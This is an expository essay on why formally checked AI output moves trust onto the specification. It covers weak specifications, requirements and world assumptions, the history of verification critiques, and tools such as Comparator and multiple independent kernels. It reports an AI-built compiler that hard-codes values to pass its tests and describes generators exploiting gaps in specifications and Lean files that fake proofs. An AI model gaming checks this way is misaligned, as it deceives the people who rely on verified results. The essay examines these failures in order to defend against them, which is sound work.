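# Specifications as the place where trust moves when AI outputs are formally checked

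## What a formal check compares with what

Formal verification means proving that a piece of work meets a written requirement, with a computer checking every step of the proof. The work can be a program or mathematics, where the requirement is the theorem to be proved. People write the requirement and the proof in a proof assistant, software such as Lean or Rocq whose language is strict enough for a computer to follow. For a long time, writing proofs by hand took so much work that only a few fields, where errors are very expensive, made much use of them. AI systems now write the proofs, and often the programs and mathematics they are about.

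A formal check compares an output with a specification, which is a precise, machine-checkable statement of what the output must satisfy. For software, the output is the implementation, the code that runs. Lahiri (2026) writes in *Intent Formalization*, a survey article from Microsoft Research, that the specification describes what the code should do and verification checks that the code does it. Intent, by contrast, is what the people who asked for the output wanted, whether or not anyone has written it down. It enters the comparison only as far as someone has put it into the specification.

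### Preconditions and postconditions

A program specification usually has a precondition, which must be true before the code runs, and a postcondition, which must be true when the code finishes. The beginner's guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, illustrates both with a routine that takes two integers, x and y, and returns x + y as "more" and x − y as "less". The programmer adds the postcondition that "less" is smaller than x and "more" is larger. Dafny rejects the program because x + y is not larger than x if y is zero or negative. Adding the precondition that y is greater than zero fixes this. The routine now has to satisfy the postcondition only when y is positive, and whoever calls it must make sure that y is positive.

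A precondition limits what a proof guarantees. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, an essay from the developers of Lean, describes how an AI agent rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. The theorem requires the data to be smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes (one gibibyte), so it guarantees nothing about larger files. Nobody had asked for that limit. The agent chose a bound that was sufficient for the proof, and according to the essay, a human engineer would probably have removed it.

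### A sorting function that does not sort

Suppose someone wants a function that takes a list of whole numbers and puts them in order, and suppose the specification they write requires only that the output be in ascending order. In Lean this takes two lines:

```lean
def Ascending (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs : List Nat, List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (f xs)
```

Here `f` stands for whatever function someone submits, `xs` for the list it receives, and the upside-down A for "for every". The rest of the second line requires that no number in the output be larger than a number that comes after it. Now take a function that ignores its input and always returns the empty list:

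```lean
def alwaysEmpty (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem alwaysEmpty_passes : Ascending alwaysEmpty :=
  fun _ => List.Pairwise.nil
```

An empty list contains no numbers, so no two of them are in the wrong order. The function therefore satisfies the specification on every input, and the last line above is a complete proof of that, which Lean correctly accepts. The fault is in the specification, which is too weak because some unwanted outputs satisfy it.

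Teachers of programming have used this trap for years. *Insertion sort exercise* (Appel, 2013) has students replace the body of a sorting routine with code that fills the array with zeros, then prove that the result meets the "sorted" postcondition. In a University of Washington lecture slide, *Another classic mis-specification*, the code meets the postcondition by overwriting the array with 1, 2, 3 and so on.

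The repair is to require as well that the output be a rearrangement of the input, with the same numbers, each occurring the same number of times:

```lean
def Sorts (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs : List Nat,
    List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (f xs) ∧ List.Perm (f xs) xs
```

The symbol between the two conditions means "and". Given the list 3, 1, 2, the always-empty function returns a list that is not a rearrangement of the input, so there can be no proof that this function meets the new specification. The zero-filling program fails for the same reason. Requiring only a rearrangement would not be enough either, because a function that returns its input unchanged meets that condition.

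These conditions are easy to mix up. *Week 9*, a chapter of a Lean programming course that builds the same two-part definition, wrongly says that returning the empty list would satisfy the rearrangement condition alone. The empty list is a rearrangement of the input only if the input is also empty. The chapter's Lean definition is still correct, and the remark doesn't affect what Lean checks.

For plain numbers, the two conditions determine the output, because a list of numbers has exactly one ascending rearrangement. They may not be enough for other data. For example, someone who sorts a staff list by department may want people within each department to stay in their original order. Programmers call this a stable sort, and according to the University of Washington slide, specifying it is more complicated still. The definition also doesn't limit how long the function may take.

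Suppose now that the person writes the specification and an AI system does the rest. The lengths in the table come from the complete worked solution in *Week 9*, which uses a simple method called insertion sort. The kernel in the last column is the small part of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects each proof.

| Piece | Length | Who writes it | What checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent ("put these numbers in order") | unwritten | nobody | no machine |
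| Specification | 4 lines | the person | Lean checks that it is well formed; no machine checks that it matches the intent |
| Implementation | 6 lines | the AI system | the kernel, by way of the proof |
| Proof | about 60 lines | the AI system | the kernel |

The person doesn't need to read the sixty lines of proof, because the kernel rejects them if they contain a mistake. But the kernel doesn't check whether the four lines of specification match what the person intended.

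### Some inputs and all inputs

Most programmers would have tested the function instead. A test runs the code on a chosen input, say 3, 1, 2, and compares the result with an expected value, here 1, 2, 3. The test oracle is whatever decides whether the result is right, usually the expected value itself. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to work by William Howden in 1978. If nobody has supplied an oracle that a machine can apply, a person has to judge the output. Lahiri counts even a single expected value as a small specification, since somebody had to decide what the right answer was.

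A test suite checks a finite set of cases from a range of possible inputs that is usually infinite, according to *Chapter 4* of SWEBOK, a reference guide to software engineering. Even when the range is finite, the tests cover almost none of it. For example, there are 2³²⁰, or roughly 10⁹⁶, lists of ten 32-bit integers. Code can pass every test and still fail on other inputs, sometimes because its author wrote it to pass the tests. The Lean developers' essay reports that a 100,000-line C compiler, which Anthropic built in two weeks with parallel AI agents, hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite.

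A proof covers every input, and the sorting example is small enough to see how. Insertion sort sets aside the first number in the list, sorts the remainder, and then inserts the first number where it belongs. The proof follows the same path:

1. The empty list is in order.
2. Inserting a number into an ordered list, just before the first number that is at least as large (or at the end if there is none), leaves the list in order.
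3. So if the function correctly orders every list of some length, it correctly orders every list that is one number longer.

This argument starts from length zero and covers lists of every length without running the function. A similar argument shows that the function doesn't lose or duplicate any numbers.

A test can still catch an error that a proof misses. The single test above, which expects 1, 2, 3, catches the always-empty function that passed the proof about all inputs. A proof against a weak specification covers every input but constrains the output only a little, whereas one test specifies the exact output for one input and doesn't check the others.

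### A theorem's statement and its proof

Mathematicians use the word "theorem" both for a claim and for the claim together with its proof. A proof assistant separates the two. "Insertion sort satisfies `Sorts`" is a statement, and the sixty lines are its proof. In mathematics, the specification is the formal statement, which consists of the claim written in the proof assistant's language and the definitions it uses.

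*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice a computer does the checking, because there are too many steps for a person. Lean comes with many tools that search for proofs, and an AI system can add its own. Nobody needs to trust these tools, because each must produce a finished proof for the kernel, which, according to Lean's manual, only checks proofs. A bug in a search tool can therefore waste time but cannot make a false theorem pass. A bug in the kernel could let one through, which is why, according to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), Lean's developers recommend running important proofs through several independently written checkers.

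The kernel is part of the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for a verified guarantee to hold. How much that includes depends on the claim. *Type Checking in Lean 4* distinguishes between claims about a program's source code and claims about its compiled form. A proof that insertion sort, as written in Lean, meets its specification requires trust in the kernel only. Extending the claim to the compiled program also requires trust in the compiler, the runtime and the hardware.

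None of this machinery checks whether the formal statement is the one that anybody meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The post's two-line Lean version ranges over the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. This makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement because it is well-formed, but will not accept a proof of it.

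People would at least notice that mis-statement, because every attempt to prove it would fail. But when a mis-statement happens to be true, the kernel correctly accepts its proof, and nothing in that result reveals the mistake. According to the manual, Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether the output meets the specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification, and the product built to it, is what people wanted. NASA's *Product Validation*, a chapter of its systems engineering handbook, describes verification as showing that "the product was done right" and validation as showing that "the right product was done". GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the software engineer Barry Boehm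 with similar questions in 1984: "am I building the product right?" and "am I building the right product?"

The always-empty function passes verification against its weak specification but fails validation the first time anyone uses it. Larger systems do this too. NASA's chapter describes systems that complete verification and then fail at a critical point in validation, which can lead to redesign, negotiation with the customer or, in some cases, cancellation. The chapter's main advice is to talk to users early and often and to have them operate the product in its intended setting, neither of which is a proof technique.

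Lahiri gives the example of the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. Each reading has an exact specification, and an AI system could write a program for either and prove it correct. Only the person who asked can say which one they meant, so Lahiri concludes that a specification has no oracle except the user. Automatic methods can estimate whether a specification is too weak, but they measure it against examples of right and wrong answers, which also have to come from someone who knows what the program is for.

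### Output longer than anyone reads

Anyone could read all seventy lines of the sorting example, but much AI output is now too long for anyone to read in full. By Hales's account, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack equal spheres, took people about 20 work-years and came to some 500,000 lines. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic announced in September 2026 has 13 million lines, generated in 11 days. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis released that November has 17 million, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. Ordinary software is also becoming harder for people to read in full. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, reports that at Meta the code in each change landed by a human grew by 106%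 in a year and the number of changes per developer by 51%, while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. In that survey, 47% said that their organizations rely on AI agents to review the code those same agents wrote, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. Two years after advising programmers to review every generated line, Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, tells them that they need not read all the code, provided that every change gets some review and a person is responsible for the decision to ship it.

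## The argument that checking moves trust to the specification

When a proof runs to millions of lines, the specification may be the only part a person reads. How much they can conclude from it depends partly on things the specification doesn't cover, because people usually want a program to make something happen outside the computer.

Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, mentions that cyclists often have trouble with automatic traffic lights. The lights respond to metal detectors under the road, and a bicycle doesn't contain enough iron to trigger them. Three statements are involved:

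- R, the wanted result: every vehicle that stops at a red light gets a green light within two minutes.
- S, the specification: within two minutes of a signal from the detector, the controller turns the light green.
- W, the assumptions about the world: every vehicle that stops at the light triggers the detector as it arrives.

If S and W are both true, R follows. An AI system could write the controller's program and prove that it satisfies S for every pattern of signals the detector might send. But the cyclist would still be waiting, because W is false. Rereading the program or the proof wouldn't reveal the fault.

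The software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson developed this way of dividing up a problem in papers published between 1992 and 2000. *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997) presents its mature form. According to Zave, the 1997 paper shows that requirements are only about the environment, the part of the real world that the system is meant to affect. R, for instance, is about roads and vehicles. The program can affect them only through the detector and the lamps, so W has to state how those devices are connected to the roads and vehicles.

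The argument that checking moves trust then goes like this:

1. If the checker works, a formal check establishes that the output satisfies S.
2. People rely on the output because they want R.
3. Satisfying S is a good reason to expect R only if S and W together imply R, and W is true.
4. The check on the output tests neither of those conditions.
5. So anyone who relies on a checked output to get R is trusting the checker, S and W.

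Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, gives a version of the argument for mathematics. Once Lean has checked a proof, a judge only has to decide whether the formal theorem is the one people meant, which no formal oracle can do. W matters little here because, as Smith says, mathematics is unusual in that its subject matter already consists of abstract structures, so the model is close to the thing modelled. For a program that controls a traffic light or a radiotherapy machine, W can be the largest of the three.

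### Adding up the chances of error

If an output passes its check but R still fails, at least one of three things has happened: the checker accepted an output that doesn't satisfy S, W is false, or S and W together don't imply R. The chance that R fails is therefore at most the sum of the chances of these three things, whether or not they are independent.

The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic. They compare a formal check with an ordinary code review that misses one in five violations of S.

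| What goes wrong | Code review | Formal check |
|---|---|---|
| The output doesn't satisfy S, but passes | 20% | 0.01% |
| S and W together don't imply R | 3% | 3% |
| W is false | 2% | 2% |
| Upper bound on the chance that R fails | 25% | 5.01% |

The check cuts the bound by about four fifths without improving S or W, so their share of the bound rises from a fifth to 99.8%. Trust "moves" in the sense that S is as reliable as before, but little else is left to go wrong. With these numbers, eliminating kernel bugs would lower the bound by 0.01 percentage points, while halving the chance of a faulty specification would lower it by 1.5 points.

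The bound counts every gap in S as a failure, which is too pessimistic for most human programmers. Even a careless programmer who is trying to sort a list will almost never write a function that always returns the empty list, so the gap that allows it may do no harm for years. An AI system that generates candidates until one passes is more likely to exploit such a gap. Suppose one candidate in a million does the intended job and one in ten thousand merely fits through a gap in S. The checker accepts both kinds, so useless accepted outputs outnumber good ones by a hundred to one. This requires no intention to deceive, only that candidates fit the gap more often than they do the intended job. The AI-built C compiler that hard-codes values to pass its tests is an example, and *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* warns that a sufficiently adversarial system can overfit to any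 fixed testing strategy. The essay's claim that a proof "cannot be gamed" is true of S, since a proof covers all inputs, but not of R, because the always-empty sorting function was validly proved to meet S even though it doesn't sort.

### Program verification and its critics

The argument is decades older than AI-written code and began as part of an attack on verification. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. Mathematicians explain the proof to colleagues, referees read it, and other people restate and use it, which brings out errors. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that nobody would do this for the verification of a program, which in their imagined example runs to 20,000 lines for a 300-line program, and concluded that verification was bound to fail.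 According to Computational Complexity (2021), a blog on theoretical computer science, funding for verification fell afterwards and students were steered away from the field.

That main claim has not held up. De Millo and colleagues ruled out fully automatic verification and predicted that for real programs the message on the screen would never read "VERIFIED". Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, lists a verified operating system kernel, a verified C compiler and a verified cryptographic protocol stack. AI systems have since produced checked proofs of more than ten million lines. The check is useful even if nobody reads those proofs, provided that the checker is small enough for people to inspect.

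Two objections that take up only a paragraph each in the 1979 paper have lasted much better. The first is that the requirement for a program is informal and the program is formal, so somebody has to get from one to the other, and that step can't itself be formal. Its three authors, "antiformalists" themselves, didn't consider this an argument against verification. They only wondered how people who believed in formal proof could account for it. The second objection is that showing a program consistent with its specification has value only if the two "are independently derived". In practice, they wrote, programmers change the program because of what they know about the specification, and change the specification because of how the program failed. After enough rounds, neither is an independent test of the other.

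Smith gave *The Limits of Correctness* at a 1985 symposium in Budapest on unintentional nuclear war. The talk opens with a false alarm from October 5, 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar was picking up reflections from the rising moon. The people assessing the threat didn't believe the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. Smith argues that a proof of correctness would probably not have prevented the false alarm. The designers hadn't thought of the moon, so their specification would have left it out too, and a program that reported the moonrise as an attack could have satisfied it.

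Smith wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency", because they prove only that two formal descriptions agree. His example in the talk is a program that takes a number C and must return A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. If the specification rules out 1, the program can return −1 and −14. Ruling out negative numbers as well makes the specification too strong, because no program can satisfy it when C is prime. When a proof attempt fails, Smith adds, there is no more reason to believe the specification than the program, and people usually adjust both. He still thought the exercise was useful, because trying to write a proof forces people to spell out their model of the problem, and they find many of their mistakes while doing it. That benefit goes to whoever does the proving, which is now often an AI system.

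James Fetzer's *Program verification* (1988) argued more sweepingly that people can verify an algorithm by deduction, because it is a logical structure, but not a program, which is a causal model of that structure. Verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance was therefore "not even a theoretical possibility". In Zave and Jackson's terms, the claim that a chip carries out its instructions as the manual describes belongs in W, alongside the claim about vehicles and metal detectors, and no proof about a program's text makes it true. Fetzer is right if a guarantee has to be unconditional, but his objection doesn't rule out the weaker guarantee that R holds as long as W does, which is the one a careful engineer would offer anyway.

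Edsger Dijkstra, one of the best-known advocates of proving programs correct, accepted that there was a gap and thought it could be useful. In his talk *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988), he called a program "half a conjecture", with the specification as the other half, and said the programmer's task was to turn the whole conjecture into a theorem. He proposed teaching this to first-year students in a programming language that no computer on campus could run, so that they wouldn't be tempted to test their programs. Several computer scientists objected in print. In his reply, published in 1989, Dijkstra described the specification as a "logical firewall" between two concerns. The pleasantness problem is whether people would be happy with an engine that meets the specification, and the correctness problem is how to design such an engine. He thought psychology and experiments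 were the best tools for the first, and symbol manipulation for the second.

About twenty years later, Jackson quoted this passage in *Engineering and Software Engineering* and answered that the firewall "is more apparent than real". Even a programmer who only has to print the first thousand primes needs to know what a prime is, and the specification relies on that knowledge without stating it. The separation fails more obviously with a radiotherapy machine. People have to judge the system by whether patients get the prescribed dose in the prescribed place, so its developers need to understand the equipment, how staff position the patient, and what the radiologist does.

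The two positions are easier to reconcile than the tone of the exchange suggests. Dijkstra's firewall protects whoever writes the proof, but not whoever writes S. An AI system can prove that a controller satisfies S without knowing anything about roads, and any knowledge it does have doesn't affect whether the proof is valid. Choosing S, however, requires knowing which W it will have to work with.

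### Whether trust shrinks as it moves

Moving trust to the specification is worthwhile if the specification is easier to judge than the work being checked. Miranda (2026) argues in *Asking the Right Question* that it is. Most people could never audit a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the theorem is short, and someone who wants to rely on a Lean proof needs to check only that the Lean statement expresses it. Miranda calls this "dramatically cheaper" than checking the proof. Anthropic's proof of the theorem has 13 million lines, while the bare statement fits in two, although a reader also has to know the definitions those two lines use.

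A short statement can still be wrong, like the two-line version on the Xena blog that allows zero. Miranda considers a valid proof of the wrong statement worse than no proof.

Kleppmann makes this argument about software. As of 2009, the verified operating system kernel seL4 had 8,700 lines of C. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. Kleppmann expects AI to take over the proofs while people write the specifications, which he calls "vastly easier and quicker" to write.

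That is surely right, but the comparison with the proof matters less for software than for mathematics. A mathematician who doesn't trust the formal statement has to read the proof. Someone who wants to know whether a program works would normally read or test the program, and the 200,000-line proof didn't exist before verification. So the useful comparison is between the specification and the 8,700 lines of C, but Kleppmann doesn't say how long the specification is.

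The Lean developers' essay does offer a very short specification, the one-statement theorem about zlib, but it is short partly because it leaves a lot out. The theorem requires only that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. It doesn't require files to get smaller or other zlib software to be able to read them, so a "compressor" and decompressor that both return every file unchanged would satisfy it. For the program's remaining behaviour, the AI agent ran the library's existing tests. The essay also suggests using a slow, obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. This can save a lot of reading when the fast version is full of optimizations, but somebody still has to read the slow program and agree that it is obviously correct.

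The opposite view is that for ordinary software there may be no saving. In *The Specification Spectrum* (2026), Livshits argues that a complete formal specification of a messy real-world application is often much longer and harder to write than the application itself, and calls this "specification inversion". Livshits adds that each line of the specification probably takes more thought than a line of code. A verified core also has to work with unverified databases, caches and open-source libraries, each of which adds something to W. De Millo and colleagues made a similar point in 1979, writing that specifications of real systems are often about as large as the systems themselves. Their extreme example was the payroll of the French national railway, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for uphill work and one for downhill. No definition can reduce those rates to two lines,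 because each one is a separate decision.

A specification as long as the program can still be worth writing. Suppose one person writes the railway's 3,000 rates into a specification and another writes them into the program, and each gets one rate in fifty wrong. The program alone would contain about 60 wrong rates. If their mistakes are independent, both people will get the same rate wrong only about once in 2,500, so one or two rates will be wrong in both versions. The check exposes the other mistakes, and somebody then has to look at the pay agreement to see which version is right. But if one author writes both, or copies the rates from the program into the specification, the same 60 errors can appear in both, and the proof will still succeed. De Millo and colleagues' condition about independence therefore matters most where the specification is long. AI systems make this condition harder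 to meet, because one system can easily write both the specification and the program from the same misreading.

Kleppmann and Livshits argue from experience and a few cases, and neither has compared the lengths of specifications and programs across many projects. In the cases they and the others give, checking a specification instead of a program saves the most work when one short statement captures everything people want. That is common in mathematics, where, according to Computational Complexity, it is usually clear what there is to prove. In software, the saving depends on how much of the program's behaviour people are willing to leave unspecified.

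### Where the chain of specifications ends

In the traffic-light example, it is worth writing R and W in a formal language too, and having a machine prove that S and W imply R. This removes one way to fail, and it makes somebody write down the assumption that "every vehicle triggers the detector", so that people it affects, such as cyclists, might see it. But R is now a specification as well, and someone has to ask whether it is right. Does "vehicle" include bicycles? Is two minutes acceptable for an ambulance? The town could write a further specification about journey times and accidents and prove that R serves it, but someone would then have to ask whether that specification was right.

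Smith describes such a chain for missile defence. The people want peace, and the President takes this to mean a strong defence. The Defense Department takes that to mean nuclear weapons systems, whose designers ask for control systems that monitor radar signals. Several steps further down, a technician has to write a program that responds to the difference between a two-volt and a four-volt signal on a particular wire. That program could be provably correct. In principle, each link above it could have its own specification and proof, except the first, because what people want isn't a formal object.

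De Millo and colleagues open their paper with the logician J. Barkley Rosser's question to anyone who offers a precise definition to match a vague idea: "How do you intend to show that they are the same?" Zave and Jackson's scheme allows for this question by including what they call designations. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary based on their 1997 paper, defines these as informal descriptions of what the basic formal terms mean in the real world. A definition can explain one formal term using others, but eventually it reaches terms such as "vehicle", and someone has to say in plain words what counts as one.

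So adding levels never removes the informal step, but it does change who can judge it. Few people know whether a program should treat two volts differently from four, whereas most could say whether a cyclist should get a green light. A higher-level R is easier to agree with, but connecting it to the program takes a longer W, and it is harder to believe every assumption in it. To get from the voltage to the cyclist, W has to cover the wire, the detector and the iron in a bicycle frame. To get from the voltage to peace, it would have to cover what foreign governments will do.

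At the top of the chain, the only check left is to use the system and see whether it works. Smith notes that people mostly accept programs because they have worked well enough in their real setting for some time, and that a proof is at best extra insurance. A town can discover a problem with bicycles within a week of switching on its traffic lights, and fix the lights. A hospital can measure the dose that a radiotherapy machine delivers before treating anyone. But the missile defence system that the United States was planning in 1985, with an estimated ten million lines of code, could only have a real trial in a war. Smith points out that a simulation would not be an adequate substitute, because its designers would build it from the same model of the world as the program.

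## How a proof checker narrows trust to the stated theorem

In mathematics, where little depends on assumptions about the physical world, a reader can accept a proof that nobody has read if they can settle a few questions about the files that contain it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. A month later the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four such questions on Xena:

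1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

People have to answer the first question themselves. Software can do most of the work of answering the other three, but running Lean on the file and looking for error messages is not enough.

### Matching the paper to the Lean file

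An expert can usually check quickly whether a short Lean statement matches a paper's main theorem, and this is worth doing even when nobody suspects a mistake. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. A reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think that Lean had checked the whole conjecture.

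Comparing a formal statement with the intended theorem takes much longer when the statement depends on thousands of lines of new definitions, but the comparison doesn't have to cover the proof's intermediate results. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, compared parts of Anthropic's proof with the papers it draws on, using one AI agent to look for differences and another to check the first agent's report. Some intermediate results covered only the special case that the proof needed, and others used different definitions. Asher found no mathematical error among these differences, and they don't affect the final theorem, because the kernel checks each step as written in the Lean file. They would matter to someone who reused an intermediate result assuming it matched the published one.

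### What a successful build leaves open

Compiling a long proof can take a lot of computing power and memory. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, he put them in a sandbox, an environment that separates a program from the rest of the machine, and soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he couldn't say anything about the proof until he had seen it compile, so the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The sandbox was a sensible precaution because compiling a Lean file can also run code from that file. Mathematicians use this feature to add notation and proof tools to Lean, but such code could also delete files or change how Lean reads later lines.

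A file can also compile without proving anything. Lean accepts `sorry` in place of a missing proof and gives only a warning. It also lets people declare axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and one of these can be the theorem they want to prove. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on and shows whether its proof relies on `sorry`. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms. One treats two statements that imply each other as equal, one is a form of the axiom of choice, and one is about grouping together objects that count as the same.

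*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let one proof-search tool report success even though the kernel had not checked the theorem in the ordinary way. The usual warning didn't appear, so an evaluation that didn't look closely enough could miss the problem. The bug affected at least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI system that writes Lean proofs.

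A proof can have a longer list of axioms for legitimate reasons. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026), an algebra paper, uses 25 small programs to run its largest computations outside the kernel, because those computations are too big to run inside it. It also takes two published results as axioms. The paper lists these dependencies, so a reader knows that accepting the theorem means trusting Lean's compiler and two other papers as well as the kernel.

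### When the screen shows a different theorem

Buzzard's third question would be easy if people could rely on what they see on the screen. Robert Pollack discussed this problem in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998). A reader can leave the proof to a simple checker but still has to read the formula it proves. A proof assistant stores formulas in an internal form that is very hard to read, so people read a printed version instead, and the code that prints it isn't part of the kernel.

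Suppose a file makes the proof assistant print "<" for the relation "less than or equal to". The kernel correctly accepts a proof that 3 ≤ 3, but the screen shows the theorem 3 < 3. In *Pollack-inconsistency* (2012), Freek Wiedijk proposed testing whether a proof assistant can read back any formula it prints and get the same formula. The proof assistant fails here because "3 < 3" reads back as a different formula, which is false. Wiedijk showed that many of the proof assistants in use at the time failed the test, and argued that a small change to their printing code would fix the problem.

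Definitions can mislead even when the theorem is printed accurately. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built seven tiny Lean files. One correctly proves that 2 + 2 = 4, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one appears to prove that 1 is prime. All seven compile. Rules about axioms and placeholders catch two of the six tricks, and a stricter check catches one that skips the kernel. The other three rely on misleading definitions and pass every automatic check, including one by a separately written kernel. They should pass, because the theorems are true under those definitions, so only someone who reads the definitions will notice the problem.

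### Comparator

The safest arrangement is for the AI system not to write the statement at all. A tool called Comparator makes this practical. Someone the reader trusts writes a "challenge" file, which contains the full statement with the proof left blank. For the sorting function, the challenge would contain the definition of `Sorts` followed by two blanks:

```lean
def mySort : List Nat → List Nat := sorry

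theorem mySort_sorts : Sorts mySort := sorry
```

The AI system supplies a "solution" file that has a program and a proof in place of the blanks. Lean's manual describes what happens next:

1. Comparator compiles the solution inside a sandbox.
2. It exports the result as plain data, which can't run any code.
3. Outside the sandbox, it runs the exported proof through the kernel.
4. It checks that the theorem in the export is the one in the challenge.

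Comparator also checks that the proof uses only axioms the user has permitted. Suppose the AI system weakened `Sorts` in its own file to require only that the output be in ascending order, then submitted the function that always returns the empty list. The solution would compile and its proof would be valid, but Comparator would reject it because the statement no longer means the same as the one in the challenge. A misleading printed symbol wouldn't help either, since Comparator doesn't compare printed text.

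However, the tool can't improve a bad challenge. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (de Moura, 2026), a set of slides by the creator of Lean, gives a challenge that asks for a number and a proof that it is greater than 37. The solution, 38, meets that requirement even if the person wanted something more.

This is a good reason to keep challenge files short and to use only definitions that other people have already examined. In the *Zulip Chat Archive*, a record of discussions among Lean users, one contributor argues for challenge files that import nothing outside Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, because they give everyone a clear target. Mathlib's definitions can contain errors, but unlike an AI system's new definitions, they belong to a library with hundreds of contributors, and other theorems already depend on many of them.

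### More than one kernel

Comparator still needs a correct kernel, which Lean's documentation for the tool lists among its assumptions. A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of something false, and a single one can be enough to prove anything, because every statement follows logically from a contradiction. This is why users are advised to run important proofs through several independently written kernels. If the user also turns on nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust, Comparator needs only one of the two kernels to be correct.

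Checking a proof with several kernels helps more if the kernels fail independently. As an invented example, suppose each kernel has a 1 in 100 chance of accepting a particular false proof. If the failures are independent, the chance that every kernel accepts it is 1 in 10,000 with two kernels and 1 in a trillion with six. But suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that all the kernels share a mistake that makes them accept the proof, perhaps because their developers followed the same faulty design. The total chance is then about 1.1 in 1,000 with two kernels and still about 1 in 1,000 with six.

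Proving that a kernel is correct goes further. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a project to write a Lean kernel in Lean and verify it, which exposed one soundness bug before the verification was complete. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a newer kernel, con-leche, with a finished proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close supervision from the Lean developer Joachim Breitner.

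That proof relies on Lean's official kernel, which checked it, and on the assumption that set theory is consistent. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Hales finds some reassurance about Lean's logic in a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which showed how to translate a similar type theory into set theory with some additional axioms, so that a contradiction in one would also be a contradiction in the other. Few mathematicians worry that set theory is inconsistent. A more realistic worry is a bug in the compiler or runtime that turns con-leche into a working program, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. The Rust version, con-ron, has a proof that it follows the same checking algorithm. By de Moura's reasoning, the same bug is very unlikely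 to exist in both Lean's compiler and Rust's.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It says that all the function's zeros, other than those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, have real part ½. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, but no paper. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the code came in 175,187 files with no comments. A prose version that Alpöge drafted with Claude had passed 250,000 pages, and he decided not to publish it. He wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

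The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the following day, going through Buzzard's questions in order. The first was the easiest, because Mathlib already had a definition called `RiemannHypothesis` that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Under that definition, the hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor equal to −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is ½. The formula uses n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at zero, the detail that made the Fermat statement on Buzzard's blog false. The definition excludes s = 1 because the zeta function has no ordinary value there. Lean requires functions to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one, and the exclusion keeps that value from affecting the hypothesis.

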